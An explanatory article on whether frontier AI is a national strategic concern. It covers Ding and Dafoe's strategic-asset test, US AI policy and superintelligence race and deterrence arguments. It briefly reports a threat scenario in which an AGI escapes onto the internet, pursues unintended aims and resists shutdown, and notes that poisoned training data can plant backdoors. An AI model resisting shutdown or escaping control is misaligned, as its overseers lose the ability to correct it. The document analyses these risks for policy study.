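# Is frontier AI a national strategic concern? Cybersecurity, military strategy and national security

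## What makes a technology a national strategic concern

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build these models and sell them for ordinary work such as writing, programming and research. The US government began to treat AI as a national security matter in the late 2010s. In the spring of 2026 it began to treat individual commercial models that way, because they were good at finding ways to break into other people's computers. People disagree about whether the government is right to do this. Part of the disagreement is about AI itself. The rest is about what makes any good or technology a strategic concern of the state, and not just a matter for its buyers and sellers. Economists and strategists have disagreed about that question since the 1950s.

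### Terms

The list of frontier models changes quickly. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026), a guide for chief information officers, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By October, Anthropic's most capable models already included Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, according to an update to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). US policy uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which includes only models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold in a classified test, according to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

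Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until its outputs are good. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer loses those controls once the weights are released. Such releases are common. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) counts three major ones within about three weeks of April 2026, from Google, Alibaba and the Chinese company DeepSeek. An AI agent is a model that takes actions over many steps with software tools. It might read a program, test for a suspected flaw, and try again when the test fails.

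A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across most of an economy and keeps improving. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Better optical fibre, for instance, speeds up ordinary data traffic, and Ding and Dafoe (2021) note in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that it also improves missile guidance. "Dual-use" can also describe a tool that can protect or harm, a sense that matters a good deal for AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the programmer fixing them and the intruder who wants to exploit them.

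### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls AI a national security issue may mean that it matters a great deal to the nation, that it needs attention at the top of government, or that it justifies exceptional powers, such as forcing a company to hand over a model or forbidding its release.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Wheat matters to every nation, yet in normal times no head of government has to think about it, because many countries grow it and anyone can buy it. A problem can also deserve a president's time without justifying emergency law, since presidents mostly work with budgets, appointments and diplomacy. Scholars of securitisation worry specifically about the step to exceptional powers. They study how presenting an issue as a threat to survival comes to justify measures people would otherwise reject.

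### Ding and Dafoe's test

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, wanted to know when a technology needs attention from the highest levels of the state. Earlier writers had mostly seized on a single feature. Some called a good strategic if armies could use it, others if buyers could find no substitute for it. Trade economists looked for industries with a lasting head start or with large benefits to other industries. Ding and Dafoe combined these ideas in one formula:

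*strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization*

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport scores higher than high-end fashion because it contributes more to growth.

An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than those who make the decision. A firm that pays for research into a basic technology captures only part of the gain, so it invests less than the nation would want. Ding and Dafoe extend the idea to armed services, since a navy that sets its own priorities has little reason to consider the benefits to the air force. This factor measures how badly firms and single agencies will handle the asset if the state does not intervene. In their view, even nuclear weapons may score low on this factor when a state already takes full account of their effects.

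Nationalization here means the degree to which the benefit or harm falls on one nation and not on its rivals. It does not refer to state ownership. Fundamental medical research scores low because it helps patients everywhere.

Because the factors are multiplied, a score near zero on any one of them brings the product near zero, however high the others are. With invented scores between 0 and 1, a technology with 0.9 for importance, 0.9 for externality and 0.05 for nationalization comes to about 0.04, while one with 0.5 on each factor comes to 0.125. Adding the scores would rank the first technology higher, at 1.85 to 1.5. Ding and Dafoe give the example of the M240 machine gun, which infantry platoons cannot do without, but which most nations can make or buy so easily that it creates no externality that merits a leader's attention. They give no scale for measuring the factors and concede that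 the cutoffs are unclear, so anyone who applies the formula has to argue for each score.

Ding and Dafoe describe three mechanisms, or "strategic logics", that produce such externalities. The cumulative logic applies where a head start or large scale keeps latecomers out. In aircraft engines, for example, research costs are so high and the learning curve so steep that China's defence firms still trailed the leading producers when the paper appeared, despite government support. Private investors tend to put too little into such industries because the returns are distant and risky.

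The infrastructure logic covers assets that improve so many activities that no single owner collects most of the gain. Germany entered the Second World War with more advanced radar than Britain, but lost that advantage through poor coordination between its services, which better radar would not have fixed. The German navy, which had begun work on radar in the early 1930s, shared nothing with the air force, and nobody linked the radar units, the fighters and the commanders. In the first days of the war, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters went up to meet it. Britain had meanwhile built its weaker radar into an air defence system with standard reports on the number and course of enemy aircraft.

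The dependency logic applies to essential goods that have few substitutes and few suppliers, so that an adversary could cut them off. In the First World War, Germany needed nitrates for explosives. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British naval blockade stopped the shipments. Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might have lost the war much earlier if it had not developed synthetic nitrogen. The danger is greatest for goods a country must keep buying, since a state that already has stealth aircraft does not lose them when a foreign supplier stops selling.

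The paper gives an example for each combination of mechanism and factor. All of the assets below count as important.

| Logic | No significant externality | Externality, but shared with rivals | Externality that divides rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, a 35-nation fusion project | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA techniques since 1980 |
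| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits (chips) since 1980 |

Wright (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, a short summary of the paper, compares oil for a naval fleet, which scores high on importance, externalities and nationalization, with cotton for high-end fashion, which scores low on all three. A fleet without fuel stays in port, while a shortage of luxury cotton does the nation little harm. Ding and Dafoe find all three logics of externalities in oil: a few large producers dominate the industry; oil upgraded whole economies and armed forces in ways that no single firm or ministry had full reason to pay for; and countries burn so much of it that they struggle to stockpile against a cutoff. A fashion house that loses its cotton supplier, by contrast, bears most of the loss itself. On nationalization, Japan depended on the United States for 80 percent of its oil before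 the American embargo of 1941, which had devastating effects on Japan's forces. A rise in the price of luxury cotton would not change the balance of power between countries.

Oil also shows that the logics can conflict. Churchill considered moving the British navy from coal to oil, which would give the fleet more speed and range but replace coal from British mines with oil imported from distant countries.

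A technology's strategic score changes over time. Steel, for example, lost its strategic standing as steelmaking became standard and spread. The score also depends on which state is making the assessment. Ding and Dafoe had in mind a great power that measures itself against its peers, and a state with other aims would weigh importance differently.

Ding and Dafoe show what the test adds by applying it to the American panic about Japanese technology in the 1980s. In 1986 the US Department of Commerce reported a trade deficit of $2.6 billion in "high-tech" industries, a category that included cash registers and weighing scales. Councils and commissions followed. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion. Also in 1986, the government declared the whole machine tool industry strategic and negotiated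 limits on imports. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were reducing American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, planners overlooked Avtex, the only maker of a rayon fibre that missiles and rockets required, until it announced in 1988 that it would close.

Ding and Dafoe picked these cases with hindsight and offer them as illustrations, not as proof that better labels make nations stronger. The machine tool mistake may have done little harm, because Japan's economic troubles removed the threat. The cases are still instructive because officials kept asking how important or advanced a technology was, and seldom asked what would go wrong if the state left it alone.

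A low score does not mean that a government should do nothing. Damage to the ozone layer, for example, harms all countries, so they have reason to address it by treaty rather than compete over it. A high score does not settle what a government should do either. Ding and Dafoe call it a mistake to move straight from identifying a strategic asset to adopting an industrial policy for it, because cost overruns, lobbying for subsidies and the crowding out of private investment can do more damage than the market failure the policy is meant to correct. Their test therefore helps determine whether AI needs attention at the top of government, but the case for exceptional powers needs separate evidence about whether a given power would work and what its drawbacks would be.

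### How AI entered US national security policy

On 13 August 2018 President Trump signed a defence act that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The act called for a report within six months, according to a law firm's notice, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018), but the work took until March 2021. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who were technologists, business executives, academics and security officials, according to NSCAI's *Final Report*. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, companies with a commercial interest in federal spending on AI.

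Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners feared that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that hostile states, criminals and terrorists would use AI for disinformation, cyber attacks and cheap armed drones. They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research. They also noted that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. This last worry is purely about dependency, though it concerns the hardware AI runs on and not the models.

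The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) called AI the "quintessential 'dual-use' technology" and wanted the White House to lift it "from the technical to the strategic level", with a new council under the vice president. Its executive summary proposes export controls and closer screening of foreign investment, but no power to stop an American company from releasing a model. The dangers it described were that a rival would have better AI or that the Pentagon would adopt AI too slowly.

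Congress wrote some of the recommendations into the defence act for 2021, and the commission closed that October. Later defence acts also included AI policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, many of them meant to speed up adoption. One ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. DefenseScoop reported that the committee's remit included artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

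Six days after that deadline, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems first. It wanted better safeguards against misuse before it sold models of this class widely.

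Most of this was a developer's account of its own product, but early users partly supported it. R&D World reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the model's help, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restricted launch a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. OpenAI soon limited its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved partners.

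The Trump administration, which had favoured light regulation, argued for weeks over how to respond. It planned to sign an order on 21 May under which developers could voluntarily share models with the government up to 90 days before release, but called off the ceremony after objections from Silicon Valley. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, reports that these reached the White House by telephone in the final hours. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day window, Executive Order 14409, which expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a sharp change of course, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) credits the change to the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Both were written around the time of the signing and rely largely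 on public reports of a private debate, although the timing fits. On the day of the signing Anthropic widened access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200. In October it opened a three-tier scheme through which security professionals who pass its checks can apply to use Mythos's successors.

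## The case for treating frontier AI as a decisive strategic technology

The most far-reaching argument for state attention is about AI that nobody has built yet. Its supporters expect AI to surpass human ability within years, and they think the first country to build such AI will gain a military lead that no rival can match. If they are right, frontier AI is an extreme case of Ding and Dafoe's cumulative logic, because latecomers could never catch up.

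Two works set out this view most fully. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time, so he had a financial interest in the forecast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from a similar forecast but recommends a different policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt had chaired the US commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models.

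### The argument

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument for its decisive importance has five premises:

1. AI systems will become able to do the work of AI researchers without human help.
2. Huge numbers of copies of such a system will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows.
3. A state that controls superintelligence will use it to invent weapons, and will go through decades of military progress in a few years.
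4. An advantage of that size will defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.
5. The rival will not catch up before the leader can use its advantage.

If all five hold, a government that lets another state get there first leaves its own survival to that state's goodwill.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run automated researchers equivalent to 100 million human ones, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. He estimates that better methods already make AI training about three times more efficient each year. He thinks the automated researchers could do ten years of such work in one, which would multiply efficiency by about 100,000. In his view, that would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high school student.

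He does not claim that a million times more researchers would make progress a million times faster. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers does not add chips. The last tenth of a researcher's job may also prove hard to automate, which he thinks could delay progress by a couple of years. Still, he thinks automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips by choosing better experiments, avoiding bugs and testing ideas at small scale first. His evidence is mostly informal, such as colleagues who agreed that careful checking could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He also passes on an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to frontier models if research effort matters so much. One likely answer is that academics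 have few chips. If so, the supply of chips limits progress, and the gain from automation could be well below tenfold.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to support the military half of the argument. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough if AI improves quickly at the critical moment.

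Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the example is not evidence about a rival that has them. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, that swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar possibilities, but they separate two levels of advantage. At the first, a state has a weapon that leaves nuclear deterrence in place, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. At the second, which they call a "strategic monopoly", a state can ignore its rivals' nuclear forces and impose its will. Both accounts are speculation about weapons that do not exist, and a strategic monopoly would be much harder to achieve than the first level.

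Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the AI race by protecting its laboratories against Chinese theft, building its largest computing centres at home, and bringing AI companies into work with the military and the intelligence agencies. He hopes for a lead of about two years, part of which the country could use to make the technology safe. Once China saw that it had lost, Washington would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. He sees little hope for an earlier treaty, because either side could gain so much by breaking it in secret. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that the US government has since loosened export controls.

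### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that China would attack an American bid for superintelligence before it succeeded. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had proposed a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Satellites would easily find the site of such a project, and Chinese leaders would have two reasons to stop the work. The United States could dominate China with a superintelligence it controlled, and a superintelligence it lost control of could threaten everyone, including China.

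"Superintelligence Strategy" therefore expects a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, each state spies on its rivals' AI projects. It most needs to detect an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation of AI with no humans doing the research. The paper's example is an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. Large datacentres are visible from space, and according to the paper, a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would let spies into most AI companies.

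If a project looks dangerous, the rival sabotages it, starting with methods that are hard to notice. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Because training runs often go wrong anyway, the developer might not realise that anyone had interfered. If this fails, the rival can openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power supply, then bomb the datacentre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

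A government that expects all this has little to gain from racing. It also cannot easily protect its project. An underground datacentre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. MAIM differs from MAD because a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it is finished, whereas a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards.

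*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They should tell each other which actions would bring which response, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a datacentre for the start of a war. They should also build datacentres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable. Inspections would separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. The paper suggests that AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complies, which would protect trade secrets. It presents MAIM as a way to gain time for such arrangements rather than a system meant to last for decades.

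MAIM cannot stop terrorists, who are harder to predict and threaten than states, so the strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI away from them. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that name the buyer, and officials would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. The chips could confirm which country they were in by measuring how long signals take to arrive from known landmarks, and shut down if someone had moved them. Developers would guard their model weights, verify the identity of customers who want access to hazardous knowledge, and submit their safeguards to government tests. The strategy would also ban the release of open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. It favours legal liability over a licensing system for developers, because good practice in AI safety changes every year.

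The remaining part of the strategy, competitiveness, lets states grow stronger without seeking a monopoly. They can build drones, use AI in their armed forces and the wider economy, and make advanced chips at home in case a crisis over Taiwan cuts off supply.

MAIM and Aschenbrenner's plan conflict most directly over secrecy. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories secure enough to keep China out. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection against terrorists and rogue employees, but consider protection against a superpower unrealistic and harmful. They write that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that purging them would send that talent abroad. They also argue that a laboratory nobody could spy on would alarm the rivals who most need to know what it is doing.

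### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has broken MAIM down into claims that one can judge separately. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives each claim a probability:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
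| If so, China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States will back down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. The numbers are his personal judgement, and the product is sensitive to them. Three probabilities of 80 percent would give 51 percent, and three of 50 percent would give about 13. Still, the exercise is a useful corrective to the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that MAIM is already the default, because it shows that several steps can each be likely and still be unlikely to all happen.

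Hendrycks and Khoja replied to earlier critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). Delaney, writing later, took some of their reply into account.

Some objections concern how well states can see each other's AI projects. Jason Ross Arnold points out that they see them poorly, and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, worry that a state with bad intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least offers inspections and talks to reduce them. They add that intelligence agencies already have good reason to watch foreign AI laboratories. This is a fair defence of inspections, but a weaker defence of threatening sabotage, which only works if the attacker can recognise the right moment. Even perfect spying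 might not be enough, because leaders would still have to foresee what a new technology will do. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem less convinced than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

Several critics say that MAIM lacks red lines, clear thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is such a threshold. David Abecassis objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. They also argue that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "enough", and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. This example is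 weak evidence, since an enemy may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Delaney raises the harder problem that research can be automated gradually, and the United States could keep enlarging its datacentres and training runs in steps too small to justify an attack. He also gives the best answer, which is that a rival could make its limits known through minor sabotage and increase the pressure if the Americans carried on.

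The threat may also fail even when everyone believes it. Rehman and colleagues, and separately Abecassis, note that a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that dominance is worth 100 to a government and that it spends 5 on the attempt. If rivals stop nine attempts out of ten, an attempt still brings an average gain of 5 (0.1 × 100 − 5). Sabotage alone deters this government only if it leaves less than a 5 percent chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the leader would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research, and that it might switch to safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it pressed on, other states could justifiably consider harsher measures. But then much of the deterrence comes from the prospect of a wider conflict, which makes the strategy more dangerous than one limited to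 sabotaging computers.

That makes escalation the most serious difficulty. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as the stakes become clear, as it did on nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a government whose datacentres have been attacked may not accept that it was the aggressor. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and that a Chinese missile strike on American soil would be a drastic break with that record. AI datacentres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so the United States could mistake a limited attack for a much larger one. States already carry out cyberattacks against each other, so the lower levels of MAIM seem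 plausible, but the bombing of datacentres seems much less so.

Delaney also treats whether MAIM will happen and whether it is desirable as separate questions. The second depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slower pace would help researchers learn to control superintelligence, and how one values a future in which China and the United States share power. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably escape control may accept a good deal of risk to slow it down, and has much more reason to do so than someone who thinks the control problem is manageable.

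### How large is the American lead?

All of this assumes that one country could pull far enough ahead to dominate the others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares American and Chinese models on Arena, a website that rates models much like chess players, based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464.

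The report's figure of 2.7 percent for this 39-point lead means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the standard chess rating formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 and China's best model less than 1,000. With a 300-point lead, voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 85 times in 100. Most of that lead had disappeared by February 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of the top American model. The gap has fluctuated since then but has not become large again. In March 2026, the four leading American companies were within 22 points of one another.

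Open-weight models were also close behind. The best, the Chinese model GLM-5, scored 1,454, 49 points below the best closed model. The gap had shrunk to 7 points in August 2024 before new closed models widened it. A country with no frontier developer of its own can therefore download a model that comes fairly close to the leaders, at least as judged by Arena's voters.

Arena is a poor guide to strategic power, though, because votes on whether an answer is good are weak evidence of a model's skill at hacking, weapons design or AI research. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can raise their scores by adapting models to the site. The comparison dates from the month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. The most capable American models may now be unavailable to the public, so the lead in cyber capabilities could be larger than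 the 39-point gap suggests.

In an earlier critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney put the two countries only months apart and doubted that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automating AI research could turn a short lead into a huge one. That would happen only if automation sped up research a great deal and the follower could not copy or steal what the leader had found. Suppose the leader automates its research six months before the follower and progress becomes ten times faster. By the time the follower automates, the leader will have made five years of progress at the old pace. If automation only doubles the speed, the leader will have made one year of progress.

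Even with a tenfold speed-up, a follower that accelerates equally would reach each new capability six months after the leader, so the leader would have about that long to turn an advance into usable weapons or stop its rival from catching up. That might be enough for a cyberattack, and Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking is one of the weapons that could be decisive before wider deployment. But six months is very little time to build thousands of interceptors or sensor networks that can find every submarine. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a whole nuclear arsenal. Nuclear commanders can keep their systems off outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite a devastating reply. With a short lead, a crippling cyberattack is therefore more plausible than a strategic monopoly.

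A short lead is also a problem for both strategies. Aschenbrenner writes that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, because fear of China would push the United States to race ahead without precautions. His plan needs a lead of about two years, far more than anyone reports today. Under MAIM, China has less reason to risk sabotage if it expects to catch up quickly. But its shortage of advanced chips could hold it back even if it had the same models as the United States.

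### Five problems that do not all need a decisive lead

RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a more cautious version of the security case in February 2025. Mitre (2025) presented it to a Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He called AGI plausible and its timing uncertain, and asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. Officials faced a smaller version of that question thirteen months later, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

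The problem Mitre calls "wonder weapons" is closest to the arguments of Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks. An AGI might find so many weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences that a single cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with one of its own. This is a narrower claim than victory over a nuclear power, and it is more plausible with a lead of months.

AGI could also shift the balance of power slowly, without a single decisive weapon. It might make hidden forces easier to find, or favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. So a country could lead in frontier models and still fall behind because its armed forces were slow to use them.

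AGI also poses two dangers that don't depend on one country being ahead of another. It could coach people without expert training through making dangerous weapons, such as powerful malware. Mitre cautions that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building one, but expects AI agents to take over some of the practical work. AGI might also act on its own. A system with advanced programming skills could escape onto the internet, pursue aims its makers never intended and resist their efforts to shut it down.

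The last problem is instability. Mitre argues that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do. If Chinese leaders think an American breakthrough is near and would be decisive, they may build up their forces or strike first, even if they are wrong on both counts. Government attention to AGI can feed this fear. In a talk that NSI summarised in 2025, Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems can make another worse. For example, a crash programme to develop a cyber wonder weapon first might protect the United States from a Chinese one, but it would give China a reason to act before the programme was finished.

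## The case from the breadth of AI's uses

AI could become a national concern without surpassing human ability. Police forces use it to identify faces, intelligence agencies to search images and messages, and armies to plan supplies and operations. Each user knows its own needs and failures, but no single ministry or company sees their combined effect. According to the argument from breadth, someone at the top of government therefore has to consider it.

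American security experts were making this argument before ChatGPT existed. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, lists uses in cybersecurity, intelligence, defence, homeland security, diplomacy and economic statecraft. In the Atlantic Council's *A Candle in the Dark* (2019), a former US defense secretary wrote that AI mattered more and more to every facet of national security, but the government still had no joint approach to acquiring and using it.

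### An enabling technology

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, calls AI an "enabler". It is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine, which are used in many other machines, than a missile or a submarine, which has a fairly narrow purpose. AI can steer vehicles, interpret information and help commanders coordinate their forces. Software that tags holiday photographs does much the same job as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video.

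Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, was writing about narrow AI, in which each system does one task. The same methods had many uses, but each new use needed its own program. A single frontier model can now do many of these jobs. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, covers only such general models. It leaves out image recognition and the last phase of targeting, and concentrates on scientific discovery, planning, and situational awareness (the ability to perceive and anticipate events).

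This choice exposes a weakness in the argument from breadth. The uses it lists, from face recognition to war planning, involve different products that share the name AI, and a police force can buy a face-matching system without using a language model. Pruet and colleagues note, however, that the boundary is blurring as general models take over specialised tasks.

Their most striking example concerns scientific discovery. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and might be able to find missile submarines that navies had expected to stay hidden for decades. On planning, they suggest that a side that can see more moves ahead could set traps, such as a change of supply routes that looks attractive but turns out badly many steps later. On situational awareness, they ask whether AI could work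 out secrets without spying. The British agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret for years before anyone described it publicly. A capable model might find the next such technique by itself. These scenarios are speculative, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments taking models like its own seriously, but the scenarios show how general models could matter to many parts of a state at once.

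### Does breadth make AI strategic?

Ding and Dafoe's test multiplies importance, externality and nationalization. AI's breadth of uses mostly raises its importance, because small improvements in logistics, intelligence and manufacturing can together matter more than one impressive weapon.

But spreadsheets are also used in every ministry and nearly every firm, and they don't need a president's attention. A firm that buys a spreadsheet program gets most of the benefit itself, so it has good reason to buy as many copies as it needs. Its foreign rivals can buy the same program. Spreadsheets therefore score high on importance but close to zero on the other two factors, and multiplying the three gives a score close to zero.

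Ding and Dafoe argue that AI differs on externality, because its benefits spread across so many industries and take so long to arrive that investors cannot capture most of them. They cite the economist Vernon Ruttan, who studied six general-purpose technologies and found that large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up their commercial development. This part of their case looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Pruet and colleagues report that private investment in AI in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, and that the largest cloud computing companies spent several times as much on infrastructure in 2025. By comparison, the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. Investors are plainly not neglecting frontier models, although heavy spending does not prove that firms are investing in the right things.

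The work of fitting a technology into many organisations at once is more likely to be neglected. By the mid-1980s, according to Ding and Dafoe, American weapons systems used 400 programming languages and variants, and software problems were delaying major programmes and even causing some to fail. Everyone agreed that software was important, but each service wanted to run its own projects. The Pentagon promoted a common language, Ada, through an office whose budget peaked at $7 million. When it called defence contractors together to enforce common standards, the Air Force sent nobody. The episode supports the claim that someone has to coordinate the whole effort. It also shows that a central body can choose the wrong solution, since one Pentagon executive later admitted that adopting almost any existing language would have improved cost and quality more than creating Ada did.

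Another externality arises when progress in one field does damage in another. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would have many peaceful uses, though nobody has yet confirmed a breakthrough. Pruet and colleagues point out that such materials would also make it easier to detect submarines by the magnetic disturbance their hulls cause. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on hidden submarines for nuclear deterrence. No single firm or ministry sees the whole effect, because a materials company has little reason to weigh the harm to deterrence and a navy may not hear about the research until it succeeds.

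Wide use of the same few models can also create a shared weakness. Ding and Dafoe mention that an attacker who alters even one item in a dataset may be able to plant a backdoor in a system trained on it. An agency that buys a popular model has reason to consider how such a flaw would affect its own work, but much less reason to consider what would happen if the police, the army and the power companies all had the same flaw.

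Nationalization is harder to establish. If every country can buy or copy the same models, wide use helps them all, much as medical research does. Horowitz describes two possibilities. If armies can mostly rely on civilian AI, it will spread quickly through trade, open publication and imitation, and no country will keep a lead for long. But some military systems, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, have no civilian counterpart. Those would be harder to copy, and the cost of computing could keep all but the wealthiest countries out.

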